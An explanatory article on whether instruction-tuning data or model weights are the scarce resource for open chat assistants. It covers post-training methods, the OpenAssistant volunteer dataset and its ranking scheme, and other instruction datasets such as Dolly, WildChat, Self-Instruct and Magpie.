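# Open instruction-tuning datasets and model weights: which is the scarce resource for open chat assistants?

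## What an open chat model is made of

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). What the model learns in training is stored in its weights, usually billions of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. Developers build an assistant in two steps. They first train a base model to continue text of every kind. Then they train it on material related to how an assistant should behave, and this second step is called post-training.

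Many developers let anyone download their weights, but few publish the data used in the second training step. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that outsiders lack this data more than they lack weights. Judging that argument requires a basic understanding of how the two training steps work and of what someone means by "bottleneck", since people use the word for at least three different things.

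### From base model to assistant

Pretraining, the step that produces the base model, has a simple objective. At each position in a text, training nudges the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the loss, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over the T tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

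*The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) converts loss into the probability a model gives the correct token, which is about 0.1 at a loss of 2.3 and about 0.165 at 1.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is roughly 10 at the higher loss and 6 at the lower. A model that guessed evenly among ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10.

The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A shorter phase called midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a last phase with long documents.

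A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, gives the standard example: given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to answer instead, using an instruction dataset, which is a collection of instructions paired with good answers, or of longer conversations.

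One such pair would be the question about France and the answer "The capital of France is Paris." Before training, a chat template turns the pair into a single string of tokens: a marker that opens the user's message, the question, markers that close it and open the assistant's message, the answer, and an end marker. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but developers usually compute it on part of the string only. If A is the set of positions that the answer and its end marker occupy, then

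loss = −(1/|A|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running over A only.

The question still matters because each probability depends on it, but the model is not trained to produce questions. Counting the end marker trains the model to stop. In longer conversations, developers count either every assistant message or only the last one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a model family from Swiss public institutions, includes a conversation in which the user asks about the weather in Bern, the model calls a weather tool, the tool returns "18 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and the model answers. The developers exclude what tools return from the loss because the model should use a reading rather than learn to make one up.

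Most of what a model learns from instruction tuning therefore comes from the answers, while the instructions determine which situations the training covers. The answers can be written by people or by another model. Training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher, is known as distillation, though early papers call it imitation.

Preference training needs a different kind of data, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted rewards. OpenAI's InstructGPT work set the pattern for this method in 2022, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), the paper of a volunteer project to build an open assistant, followed it. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips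 the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's attempts. The developer supplies reinforcement-learning tasks, which are repeatable problems that each have a setting, a goal, any tools the model may use, and an automatic grader. The simplest example is a mathematics problem with a known result. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that pass. This stage doesn't require written example answers, but someone must write the problems and graders that sloppy or dishonest solutions cannot satisfy.

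Developers combine these stages in different orders. The Olmo 3 "Think" models went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Xu and colleagues put reinforcement learning before DPO. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an Olmo 3 variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without instruction tuning. Post-training takes less time than producing the base model. The base model for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

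The two steps overlap somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the base model for later training. Xu and colleagues added a small share of instruction-formatted data late in pretraining and found that it improved mathematics, code and instruction following. Someone who downloads a recent base model may therefore get weights already trained on some assistant data.

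### What developers publish

A developer can release several things separately, and they are useful for different purposes.

| Published item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the finished assistant | Run it, test it, train it further |
| Weights of the base model | Build a different assistant from the same starting point |
| Post-training data | Read and audit it, alter it, use it on another base model |
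| Pretraining data | Trace behaviour to its sources, look for leaked test questions |
| Code and recipe (settings, data proportions, order of stages) | Repeat a stage with one thing changed |
| Checkpoints (weights saved along the way) | Measure what each stage changed |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, puts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in the open-weight group. His examples of fully open models are Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. He treats openness as a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two groups because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all.

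Developers sometimes withhold even some of the weights. Alibaba published the assistant Qwen 3 32B but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, not its base model, so outsiders can continue Alibaba's post-training but cannot redo it. Licences can also set conditions on using the weights. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue.

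People disagree about how much the missing data matters. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, its complete code and "data information", meaning a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This requires less than full openness, because developers may describe data they cannot share. The organisation argues in its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model.

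The weights seem to be enough for modifying a model, since one can train a downloaded model further without seeing what it was trained on. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a whole post-training pipeline run on a published base model with public instruction datasets. Studying how a model was changed by training can require more than the final weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes the way models use what they internally represent. It could follow this change in OLMo 2 through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning because the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, but for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 it could compare only the pretrained and final models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release, with checkpoints, data mixtures and code for every major stage.

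Hidden pretraining data can also spoil experiments on post-training. Ettinger and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can appear to work as well with meaningless rewards as with correct ones if the test questions were in the midtraining data. An outsider who sees only the weights cannot be sure whether they were.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The OpenAssistant paper contains an early, clear statement of the scarcity claim. Kilcher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that without broad, high-quality data, "even models with substantial size and pre-training would be inadequate" as a basis for capable, helpful and harmless assistants. They added that human feedback data is expensive to create and often remains proprietary, held by a few laboratories.

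These are three separate complaints: poor data makes a poor assistant, good data is expensive, and outsiders cannot get the data that exists. Each corresponds to a different meaning of "bottleneck". The performance bottleneck is the input whose improvement would raise performance most. The cost bottleneck is the input that would be most expensive to replace. The access bottleneck is the input that outsiders cannot get at any price.

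To describe the performance bottleneck, let P(B, D) be the score, on a specified test, of the assistant produced by post-training base model B on data D. In many of the experiments, D is only an instruction dataset, but in a full pipeline it also includes preference data and reinforcement-learning tasks. The table below gives invented scores for two base models, B₁ and the stronger B₂, with no post-training data, with an ordinary dataset D₁, and with a better dataset D₂.

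| | No data | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| B₂ | 15 | 60 | 72 |

A group that has B₁ and no data gains 35 points by adding D₁ but only 5 by moving to B₂. Data is its performance bottleneck by a wide margin, and the sentence from the OpenAssistant paper is true of this group, because even the stronger base model is a bad assistant without data. If the group already has D₁, improving the data to D₂ while keeping B₁ gains 55 − 45 = 10 points, whereas improving the base model to B₂ while keeping D₁ gains 60 − 45 = 15. The base model is now the bottleneck, though only the group's starting point in the table has changed. So someone can accept that good data is necessary and still doubt that more or better data would help most now.

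Going from B₁ and D₁ to B₂ and D₂ yields 27 points, two more than the sum of the separate gains of 10 and 15, because the better data is worth more on the stronger model. Training utility is the amount by which a model improves when trained on a given dataset, or P(B, D) minus the score without D. For D₂ it is also higher on the stronger model, at 57 points on B₂ compared with 45 on B₁. A quality score is a number that people assign to an example or a dataset before any training, hoping to predict its training utility, which depends on the model as well as the data.

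Which dataset produces the better assistant also depends on the test. The OpenAssistant project trained two assistants from the same base model, Falcon-40B, one on its own top-ranked conversations and the other on a mixture of its conversations and other instruction datasets. The first had a higher Elo-type rating (1192 against 1053), but the second scored higher on OpenAI's Evals collection (0.44 against 0.26).

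Cost and access depend on facts that a table of scores doesn't contain. Suppose the group has B₁ and D₁, and that pretraining a model like B₂ from scratch would cost $3 million, while commissioning a dataset like D₂ would cost $200,000. Suppose also that the developer of both has put B₂ online and kept D₂ private. The base model is then the performance bottleneck, because upgrading it would add 15 points and upgrading the data would add 10. It is also the cost bottleneck. But data is the access bottleneck, since B₂ is free to download. The group will presumably download B₂ and reach 60 points, and will then lack only D₂, which would add another 12. At that stage it would be right to call data the bottleneck for the group's next step, but wrong to infer that data had contributed more than the base model or was harder to produce.

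The phrase "raises performance most" is also vague until someone fixes the size of the steps. At the invented prices, the better base model adds 5 points per million dollars of replacement cost, and the better data adds 50. This per-dollar comparison is relevant to a developer who must choose between paying for a pretraining run and paying for data, but not to a group that can download B₂ for free.

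A training recipe can also be public but expensive to repeat. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Puro-2B* that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a small Hugging Face model with a public recipe, would cost $719,000 in computing. Their own 2-billion-parameter model cost less than $6,900 and comes close to the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the cost of replacing a model depends heavily on how good a replacement one wants and how cleverly one builds it.

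The difficulty of replacing data can change just as much, partly because it depends on which weights are available. Xu and colleagues needed worked reasoning for mathematics and instruction-following problems. They generated some of it with four models from other developers, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7, and kept the traces that passed verification. Where a good teacher model can be downloaded, an outsider who cannot get a developer's dataset may be able to generate a substitute.

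## How volunteers built the OpenAssistant dataset

By early 2023 developers were already generating instruction data with models, but the founders of OpenAssistant wanted people to write it. Kilcher and colleagues considered the synthetic datasets of the time weak in complexity, creativity and quality, because their makers worked from fixed lists of instruction types. Other datasets took questions from people but answers from a model. OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write both. The project published its rules, settings and rejected messages along with the data, so it is a good example of what replacing private instruction data by hand involves.

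LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research, ran the project. Its *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, a planning presentation dated 4 January 2023, described the conversations volunteers should produce. One person, the prompter, has a task in mind, and another plays an assistant who tries to carry it out. The prompter may clarify the task, extend it or change their mind, but the exchange always serves some task, unlike ordinary chat. The organisers hoped to start collecting on 15 January, and the oldest message in the final dataset dates from 16 January.

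### Trees instead of conversations

The project collected conversation trees. A tree starts with one prompt, which several people can answer. Others can follow up on each answer, and so on. Any path down from the opening prompt is a valid conversation, which Kilcher and colleagues call a thread. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2*, the description that accompanies the final version of the data, gives an example that opens with "Why can't we divide by 0?" and has two alternative explanations. Under one of them, the prompter complains that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, which a further reply explains.

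A branching conversation tree provides data for two stages of post-training. Each thread is an example for instruction tuning. When a message has several replies, volunteers can rank them, and the rankings are preference data.

In their published settings, Kilcher and colleagues aimed for nine messages per tree, with at most two replies to any message and one follow-up to each assistant reply. A prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each reply and two replies to each follow-up make nine (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). Such a tree contains four full threads and three pairs of competing replies. The team changed the settings during collection, so actual trees vary in shape.

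### The tasks

The website split the work into single steps, so no volunteer had to complete a whole conversation tree. Visitors either chose a type of step or let the site assign one at random, weighted towards what the project needed most. If someone left after ten minutes, the project kept the steps they had finished.

Many people wanted to write opening prompts. In the guidelines, the organisers asked them for questions that reflect real needs and vary in wording and politeness. They also ruled out attempts to jailbreak the assistant and requests that it could only refuse, so the dataset probably contains few examples of plain refusal.

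Replying as the assistant took more effort because writers often had to look things up, but many volunteers called it the most enjoyable task. The guidelines told writers to present only verified information unless the prompter asked otherwise, and to give at least two common viewpoints when the prompter wanted an opinion. They forbade pasting text from other sources, including ChatGPT, without editing it. The guidelines also called for concise replies, but a progress bar under the text box encouraged longer ones.

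Volunteers replying as the prompter didn't have to meet strict quality requirements. The organisers wanted variety in these replies, so a volunteer could ask for clarification, change the request, ask a follow-up question or change the conversation's direction.

In the remaining tasks, volunteers judged what others had written. In labelling, a volunteer read a message with the conversation before it and marked whether the message was spam or broke a guideline, for instance by containing hate speech or private information. The volunteer could also rate it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. In ranking, a volunteer ordered two or more replies to the same message, mainly by accuracy and helpfulness. Under the guidelines, rankers had to ignore length and place a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one.

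Volunteers could cheat by submitting ChatGPT's text as their own. The team banned the people it caught, deleted their messages and searched the rest for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that these measures cannot have removed all such text. The first release also contains 8,576 messages that the project marks as synthetic, about 5% of the total.

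### From lottery to finished tree

Prompts arrived faster than volunteers could answer them, so the project chose a limited number at random to continue and left the others waiting. Under the published settings, the site stopped asking for new prompts once 100 conversation trees were active, and for prompts in a given language once 1,000 were waiting in that language.

Three volunteers reviewed each opening prompt, because everything later in the tree depended on it. If they judged it to be spam or unsuitable, the site aborted the tree as low-grade. If the prompt passed, the tree entered the growing state, and the site issued reply, labelling and ranking tasks for it until it reached its target size or another limit. Three volunteers also reviewed each reply, and each reply had to be included in three rankings.

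A moderator could also halt a tree by hand while it was growing, and the site halted one automatically when more than 25 people had skipped replying to the same message. The site deleted any reply that received more than four red flags, and it aborted the whole tree if the opening prompt received that many.

Kilcher and colleagues describe the lottery draw as coming before the review. The order must often have been the reverse, because the final release includes 64,592 opening prompts that had passed review, and most of them belong to trees that never grew. OpenAssistant gives these totals for November 2023, when collection stopped:

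| State of the tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|
| Complete | 13,854 |
| Waiting in the lottery, with only a prompt | 44,550 |
| Opening prompt under review | 4,319 |
| Growing | 3,102 |
| Waiting for rankings | 20 |
| Halted by a moderator or automatically | 3,089 |
| Aborted as low-grade | 1,708 |

Of the 18,651 trees that had either finished or failed, 4,797 had failed, or about one in four.

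### Points, leaderboards and moderators

The project gave its unpaid volunteers points for each task, with more for an assistant reply than for a prompt. The points counted towards levels and towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Much of the reward for a message depended on how other volunteers later judged it. A reply gained points if they found it free of spam and ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if they labelled it as spam or voted it down. According to *Get Leaderboard*, a page of LAION's technical documentation, the site's record for each user included accepted prompts and replies, how many replies ranked first, second or third, and how many days in a row the user had been active.

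Deferring the points meant that careless work earned little if other volunteers noticed it. It also gave writers who wanted to climb the leaderboard a reason to write what those volunteers liked. Kilcher and colleagues report no trial without points, so it is hard to say how much the scheme improved the writing.

Moderators used a leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. There were far fewer moderators than users, and the ranking helped moderators decide where to look first. A moderator could delete a single message or everything a user had written. A wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion. Deleting a message also removed the replies below it, including good ones, because they made no sense without it. The project kept deleted messages out of the training files, but a supplementary file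 in the final release contains 19,296 messages that moderators deleted or reviewers rejected.

### Merging conflicting rankings

People who rank the same replies often disagree, and a reward model needs one order to learn from. Kilcher and colleagues treat the problem as an election in which the replies are the candidates. They use a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It works as follows:

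1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators prefer one to the other.
2. Sort these preferences by the count, largest first.
3. Go down the list and draw an arrow from the preferred reply to the other one, but skip any arrow that would close a loop.
4. Find the reply that no arrow points to, put it at the top of the final order, remove it, and repeat with what is left.

Suppose nine annotators rank the replies A, B and C. Four choose the order A, B, C. Three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. The pairs come out like this:

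| Preference | Votes | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | Draws the arrow |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | Draws the arrow |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | Skips it, because it would close a loop |

Most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no order can satisfy all three majorities. Ranked pairs drops the weakest majority, which gives the order A, B, C. Averaging the positions would have left A and B tied at 17/9, or about 1.89.

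The variant appears to lie in the way step 1 measures strength. Tideman's method is usually stated in terms of the margin of victory, whereas Kilcher and colleagues count only the annotators on the winning side. CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, teaches the method with the same count. The choice makes no difference as long as everyone ranks every reply. If w of n annotators prefer one reply to another, the margin is w − (n − w) = 2w − n, which rises and falls with w, so both measures sort the pairs identically. They can diverge only when some annotators leave some replies out. (In explaining step 4, Kilcher and colleagues write that the reply they remove is not preferred over any other. They must mean that no other reply is preferred over it.)

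The merged order then becomes training data for the reward model. From K ranked replies to the same message, the team forms every possible pair, K(K − 1)/2 in all, and minimises

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where r is the score that the reward model gives a reply and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the model scores the better reply further above the worse one. In the example, K is 3 and the pairs are A over B, B over C, and A over C. All of them count equally, although only two of the nine annotators disagreed with placing B over C and five disagreed with placing A over C. The merged order keeps no trace of how close each vote was.

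Cases like this were probably uncommon. With the published limit of two replies per message, a loop cannot occur, and three annotators always produce a majority. But the leaderboard's count of third places suggests some messages had at least three replies.

Kilcher and colleagues had a more serious worry, which was that the OpenAssistant volunteers mostly ranked answers written by other volunteers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had asked people to rank answers written by the model it was about to train further. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score the assistant's own answers. Human replies to the same question may differ in effort, spelling or knowledge, and a reward model can learn to tell them apart by these signs. The same signs may be of little use for scoring a language model's answers, which are usually fluent and alike in tone and go wrong in other ways.

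The team was already collecting rankings of human replies to filter spam, control quality and select the best threads, so it also used them to train the reward model. Its reinforcement-learning models improved on the instruction-tuned ones only on some tests, a smaller improvement than OpenAI had reported. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that using rankings of human replies may explain part of the gap, but they did not test this. They planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers, and some model-written replies did enter the trees. For example, the sample message in the description of the final release comes from an early OpenAssistant model and has a rank.

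### What the volunteers produced

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, for the first release in April 2023. The table compares that release with the final one, which covers everything collected up to 5 November 2023.

| | First release | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 | 13,854 |
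| Messages in complete trees | 92,365 | 135,174 |
| Trees with only a prompt, waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |

The dataset contains less finished material than its total message count suggests. In the first release, 78% of the trees consist of a single unanswered prompt, and only 16% are complete. The release has 69,614 assistant messages to train on, but their quality is uneven. Kilcher and colleagues recommend using only the complete trees for most purposes.

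Volunteers were willing to ask questions, but the project lacked people to answer them and, even more, people to check the answers. Under the published settings, a nine-message tree takes an estimated 45 tasks. Volunteers write nine messages, three people review each message (27 reviews), and three people rank each of the three pairs of competing replies (nine rankings). Judging other people's writing therefore accounts for 36 of the 45 tasks. The project's overall figures work out to about 57 tasks per complete tree, roughly in line with this estimate, though they include work on trees that were never finished.

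Between the two releases, the volunteers mostly worked through the backlog. The queue of unanswered prompts shrank by about 7,600. The number of trees rose by only 6%, but messages in complete trees rose by 46%, and the average complete tree grew from 8.4 messages to 9.8.

### Who the volunteers were

The first release covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate it. English is the most common because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source developers. Spanish is common because prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicised the project. Kilcher and colleagues specifically thank Carlos Santana, who makes Spanish-language videos about AI.

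In the final release, English accounts for 48% of the messages in complete trees, followed by Spanish with 21% and Russian with 10%. The method depends on having enough volunteers in each language, because one person can write any number of prompts, but completing a tree takes several others who can answer, review and rank in the same language. Only 24 of the 1,635 messages written in Korean are in complete trees, and only 1 of the 763 in Swedish.

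Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. Both figures come from a survey that the team announced on the project's Discord chat server. About 2% of the volunteers, 270 people, answered it. Active members were more likely to see the announcement and respond, so the figures describe the project's core better than its contributors as a whole. Over 95% of respondents were glad to have taken part, but people who had given up in boredom were unlikely to be on the server. Even so, 41% of respondents found the tasks repetitive.

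A small number of heavy contributors also wrote a large part of the data. This matters for the rankings too, because the reward model learns what the rankers preferred, and the points scheme pushed writers towards the same preferences. Merging rankings by majority does not help if the voters resemble each other. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its most active members.

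### Why collection ended and what became of the data

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to *OpenAssistant is Completed*, by the software developer Simon Willison, the team declared the project a success because other groups were already training on the data, but admitted that it could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams. Much of the work was checking, so it makes sense that moderation became hard to sustain.

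Some supporters did not consider the project a success. It had promised more than a dataset, and LAION still describes its vision as an assistant that can run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Around the time of the shutdown, a user called JuliaBonita, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, accused the team of poor leadership and of leaving its community without news for too long. A team member replied that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. Another participant pointed out that such a project is hard to fund. These explanations can all be true, since the thousands of people who answered questions on the site could not easily take over from the few who ran it.

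Collection continued for about two weeks after the video, and LAION now directs users to the resulting second release as the final version. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Besides the additional conversations, it includes the review results, labels and ranks for individual messages, so anyone who trains on the data can apply a stricter filter than the project did.

Researchers still use the first release as a sample of what people ask an assistant. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, catalogued 129 public collections and analysed seven closely, including 22,079 English prompts from OpenAssistant. To measure variety, they represented each prompt's meaning as a list of 384 numbers and calculated the average distance of a collection's prompts from their common centre. The average was 0.79 for OpenAssistant, the same as for ShareGPT, a collection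 of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. It was 0.50 for a set of business prompts and 0.55 for a medical one. By this measure, the volunteers' prompts were about as varied as those of ChatGPT users. The volunteers also picked up some of the same habits. Zhang and colleagues found that the characteristic phrases in the OpenAssistant prompts included "you to act as", which was familiar from lists of ChatGPT prompts circulating at the time.

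## Instruction data from employees, shared chats and other models

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both the questions and the answers, and spent most of their effort checking each other's work. Other projects avoid that effort by having a model write the answers, and sometimes the questions too. The terms set by the model's owner often limit what people may legally do with the resulting dataset.

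The table groups the best-known datasets by who wrote the instructions and who wrote the responses. Most of the sizes come from *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025). For ShareGPT and Self-Instruct, the table gives the number of prompts that Zhang and colleagues kept after cleaning.

| Dataset | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the answers | Size |
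|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-15k | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 15,011 |
| Aya Dataset | Volunteers | Volunteers | 204,114 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 181,577 |
| WildChat (early release, toxic chats removed) | Users of a free chatbot | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 529,428 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to chatbot websites | 25 models | 1,000,000 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 81,673 |
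| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 52,002 |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 1,468,352 |
| Magpie-Pro (filtered) | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 300,000 |

### Employees and multilingual volunteers

Databricks, a company that sells data-processing software, made the Dolly-15k dataset in March and April 2023 to replace Alpaca, which one of OpenAI's models had written. Databricks had just released an assistant trained on Alpaca, and people kept asking whether they could use the assistant in products, but OpenAI's terms of use restricted this. Databricks asked its staff to write the new data and offered prizes to the top 20 contributors. More than 5,000 employees took part.

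A Databricks employee first picked one of eight kinds of task, such as brainstorming, classification, creative writing or summarising. If the task needed a passage, the employee pasted one from Wikipedia. They then wrote the instruction and the answer, without using any other website or any generative AI. Partway through, Databricks also let employees answer questions that colleagues had written. It asked them to choose only questions they could expect to answer correctly, and to rephrase each question before answering it.

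The licence, CC BY-SA 3.0, allows commercial use but requires anyone who shares an adapted version to apply the same licence. Databricks warns that the Wikipedia passages may contain errors and biases, that some writers were not native English speakers, and that the topics may reflect who works at the company. Some passages still contain Wikipedia's footnote numbers. The dataset has only single exchanges, with no rankings, so it is not useful for preference training.

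Employees wrote Dolly's prompts by working through a list of task types, but the prompts were still varied. Zhang and colleagues scored their variety at 0.75, compared with 0.79 for both OpenAssistant and ShareGPT.

Dolly is in English, and OpenAssistant had struggled to finish conversations in most other languages. Cohere For AI, Cohere's non-profit research arm, set out to collect data in more languages through its Aya project. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries used a website to write prompts and answers in their own languages, correct existing pairs and review each other's work. The Aya Dataset, released in 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, covers 65 languages. It consists of 138,844 pairs that volunteers wrote and 65,270 that they corrected.

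Aya's volunteers could finish a prompt-response pair alone, so its smaller languages did not stall as OpenAssistant's had. But contributions were still very uneven. In some languages a few people wrote most of the data, so it strongly reflects their interests and style.

### Chats that people had anyway

Chat logs contain requests from real users, already paired with answers, whereas people who write prompts for a dataset have to imagine what users would want.

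ShareGPT began as a browser extension for publishing ChatGPT conversations at a public link, which people used to show their chats to friends. Researchers later collected these pages for training. Vicuna's developers trained their model, an early open assistant, on about 70,000 of the conversations in March 2023. The dataset has no clear licence, and users never agreed to have their chats used for training. Users also chose which conversations to share, presumably favouring impressive or funny ones.

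Researchers at Cornell and the Allen Institute for AI led WildChat, an attempt to collect such logs with permission. The team put a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and paid for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. Before chatting, visitors had to agree that the team could collect and publish their conversations. The team recorded each conversation with its time and the user's approximate location, replaced the user's internet address with a scrambled code, and ran software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details. It then used moderation tools to flag toxic messages, so that it could publish a version of the dataset without them.

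By May 2024, the free, anonymous chatbot on Hugging Face had collected about a million conversations from more than 200,000 IP addresses. The dataset's current licence, ODC-BY, requires little more than attribution, but it cannot override OpenAI's terms for using the answers. Moderation tools flagged more than 10% of users' messages in the full collection. Hugging Face visitors are unusually likely to be programmers, and free, anonymous access probably attracts some requests that people would rather not make from their own accounts.

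LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a demonstration site for Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of different models. After Ma and colleagues removed the conversations flagged as toxic, 732,392 remained, with only 453,889 distinct opening messages, so 38% repeated an earlier conversation's opening. The answers also vary in quality, because they come from 25 models of very different ability.

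A 2025 release expanded WildChat to more than four million conversations, including some with OpenAI's early reasoning models. ShareLM, a browser plugin also presented in 2025, lets people donate their chats with many different assistants. They can rate a conversation, or delete it before the plugin uploads it.

These collections record people's reactions as well as their requests. A user who rephrases a question, complains or gives up shows that an answer failed. A model can write a plausible complaint, but that is not evidence that anyone was dissatisfied. Companies with popular assistants collect this evidence through normal use of their products, whereas outsiders have to offer a free service or ask people to donate their conversations.

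### Models that write both sides

Self-Instruct, published in December 2022, reduced the human contribution to 175 example tasks. The procedure is a loop:

1. Put the example tasks in a pool.
2. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model once there are some, and have it continue the list.
3. Have GPT-3 write an answer to each new instruction, along with any input the task needs, such as a text to classify.
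4. Discard any instruction that shares too much wording with one already in the pool, or that a text model could not carry out, such as drawing a picture.
5. Add the rest to the pool and go back to step 2.

The team published the data under the Apache 2.0 licence and checked a random sample of 200 instructions generated by GPT-3. Of these, 92% described a sensible task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer. Three months later, a Stanford group released Alpaca, which used a simplified version of the loop with a stronger OpenAI model. Alpaca's licence excludes commercial use.

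The filter in step 4 compares wording, so it cannot prevent the model from returning to the same subjects. Zhang and colleagues analysed seven collections, and the three with the most varied prompts (OpenAssistant, ShareGPT and Dolly) were all human-written. Self-Instruct was less varied, although the researchers describe its coverage as broad and even. The most distinctive word in its prompts was "output", left over from the format the model had to write them in.

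UltraChat extended the idea to longer conversations. One copy of GPT-3.5 played the user and another answered. The makers had to keep prompting the first copy to act as the user, because it tended to start behaving like an assistant.

Magpie needs no example tasks. It uses the chat template that assistants see during instruction tuning. Its makers give an open-weight assistant only the marker that opens a user's message. Because the assistant still works by continuing text, it writes something a user might plausibly ask. The makers save that text as an instruction, submit it in the normal way to get an answer, and repeat the process millions of times. They then keep the pairs that other models score highly. The method requires control over the exact string the model receives, which people with downloaded weights have and customers of a closed chatbot usually don't. The terms of the model's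 licence also apply to the data. Ma and colleagues add that nobody has examined very closely whether instructions extracted this way are appropriate or good.

### Does it still help to have people ask the questions?

In early 2025, models trained on Magpie scored higher than models trained on any other public instruction dataset, so it was reasonable to ask whether human-written instructions were still worth collecting. Ma and colleagues took the 453,889 distinct opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, discarded the original answers, and had two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and the much smaller Gemma 2 27B, write new ones. They trained four base models on the resulting pairs and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

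| Base model | Magpie | Human instructions, Llama answers | Human instructions, Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

When paired with Llama's answers, the human instructions beat Magpie on three of the four base models. The exception is OLMo 2, for which Ma and colleagues point out that their data contains only single exchanges, while this version of Magpie has longer conversations. OLMo 2 trained on the human instructions scored higher than its Magpie-trained counterpart on the first turn (7.50 against 7.16) but lower on the second (5.39 against 6.50).

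However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the Magpie data is a third smaller and its answers come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Ma and colleagues therefore ran two fairer comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, each using the same teacher and number of examples for both sets of instructions. With 49,052 examples from the largest Llama, human instructions scored 6.20 and Magpie's 5.61. With 200,000 from Gemma, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. They conclude that the gap comes solely from the instructions.

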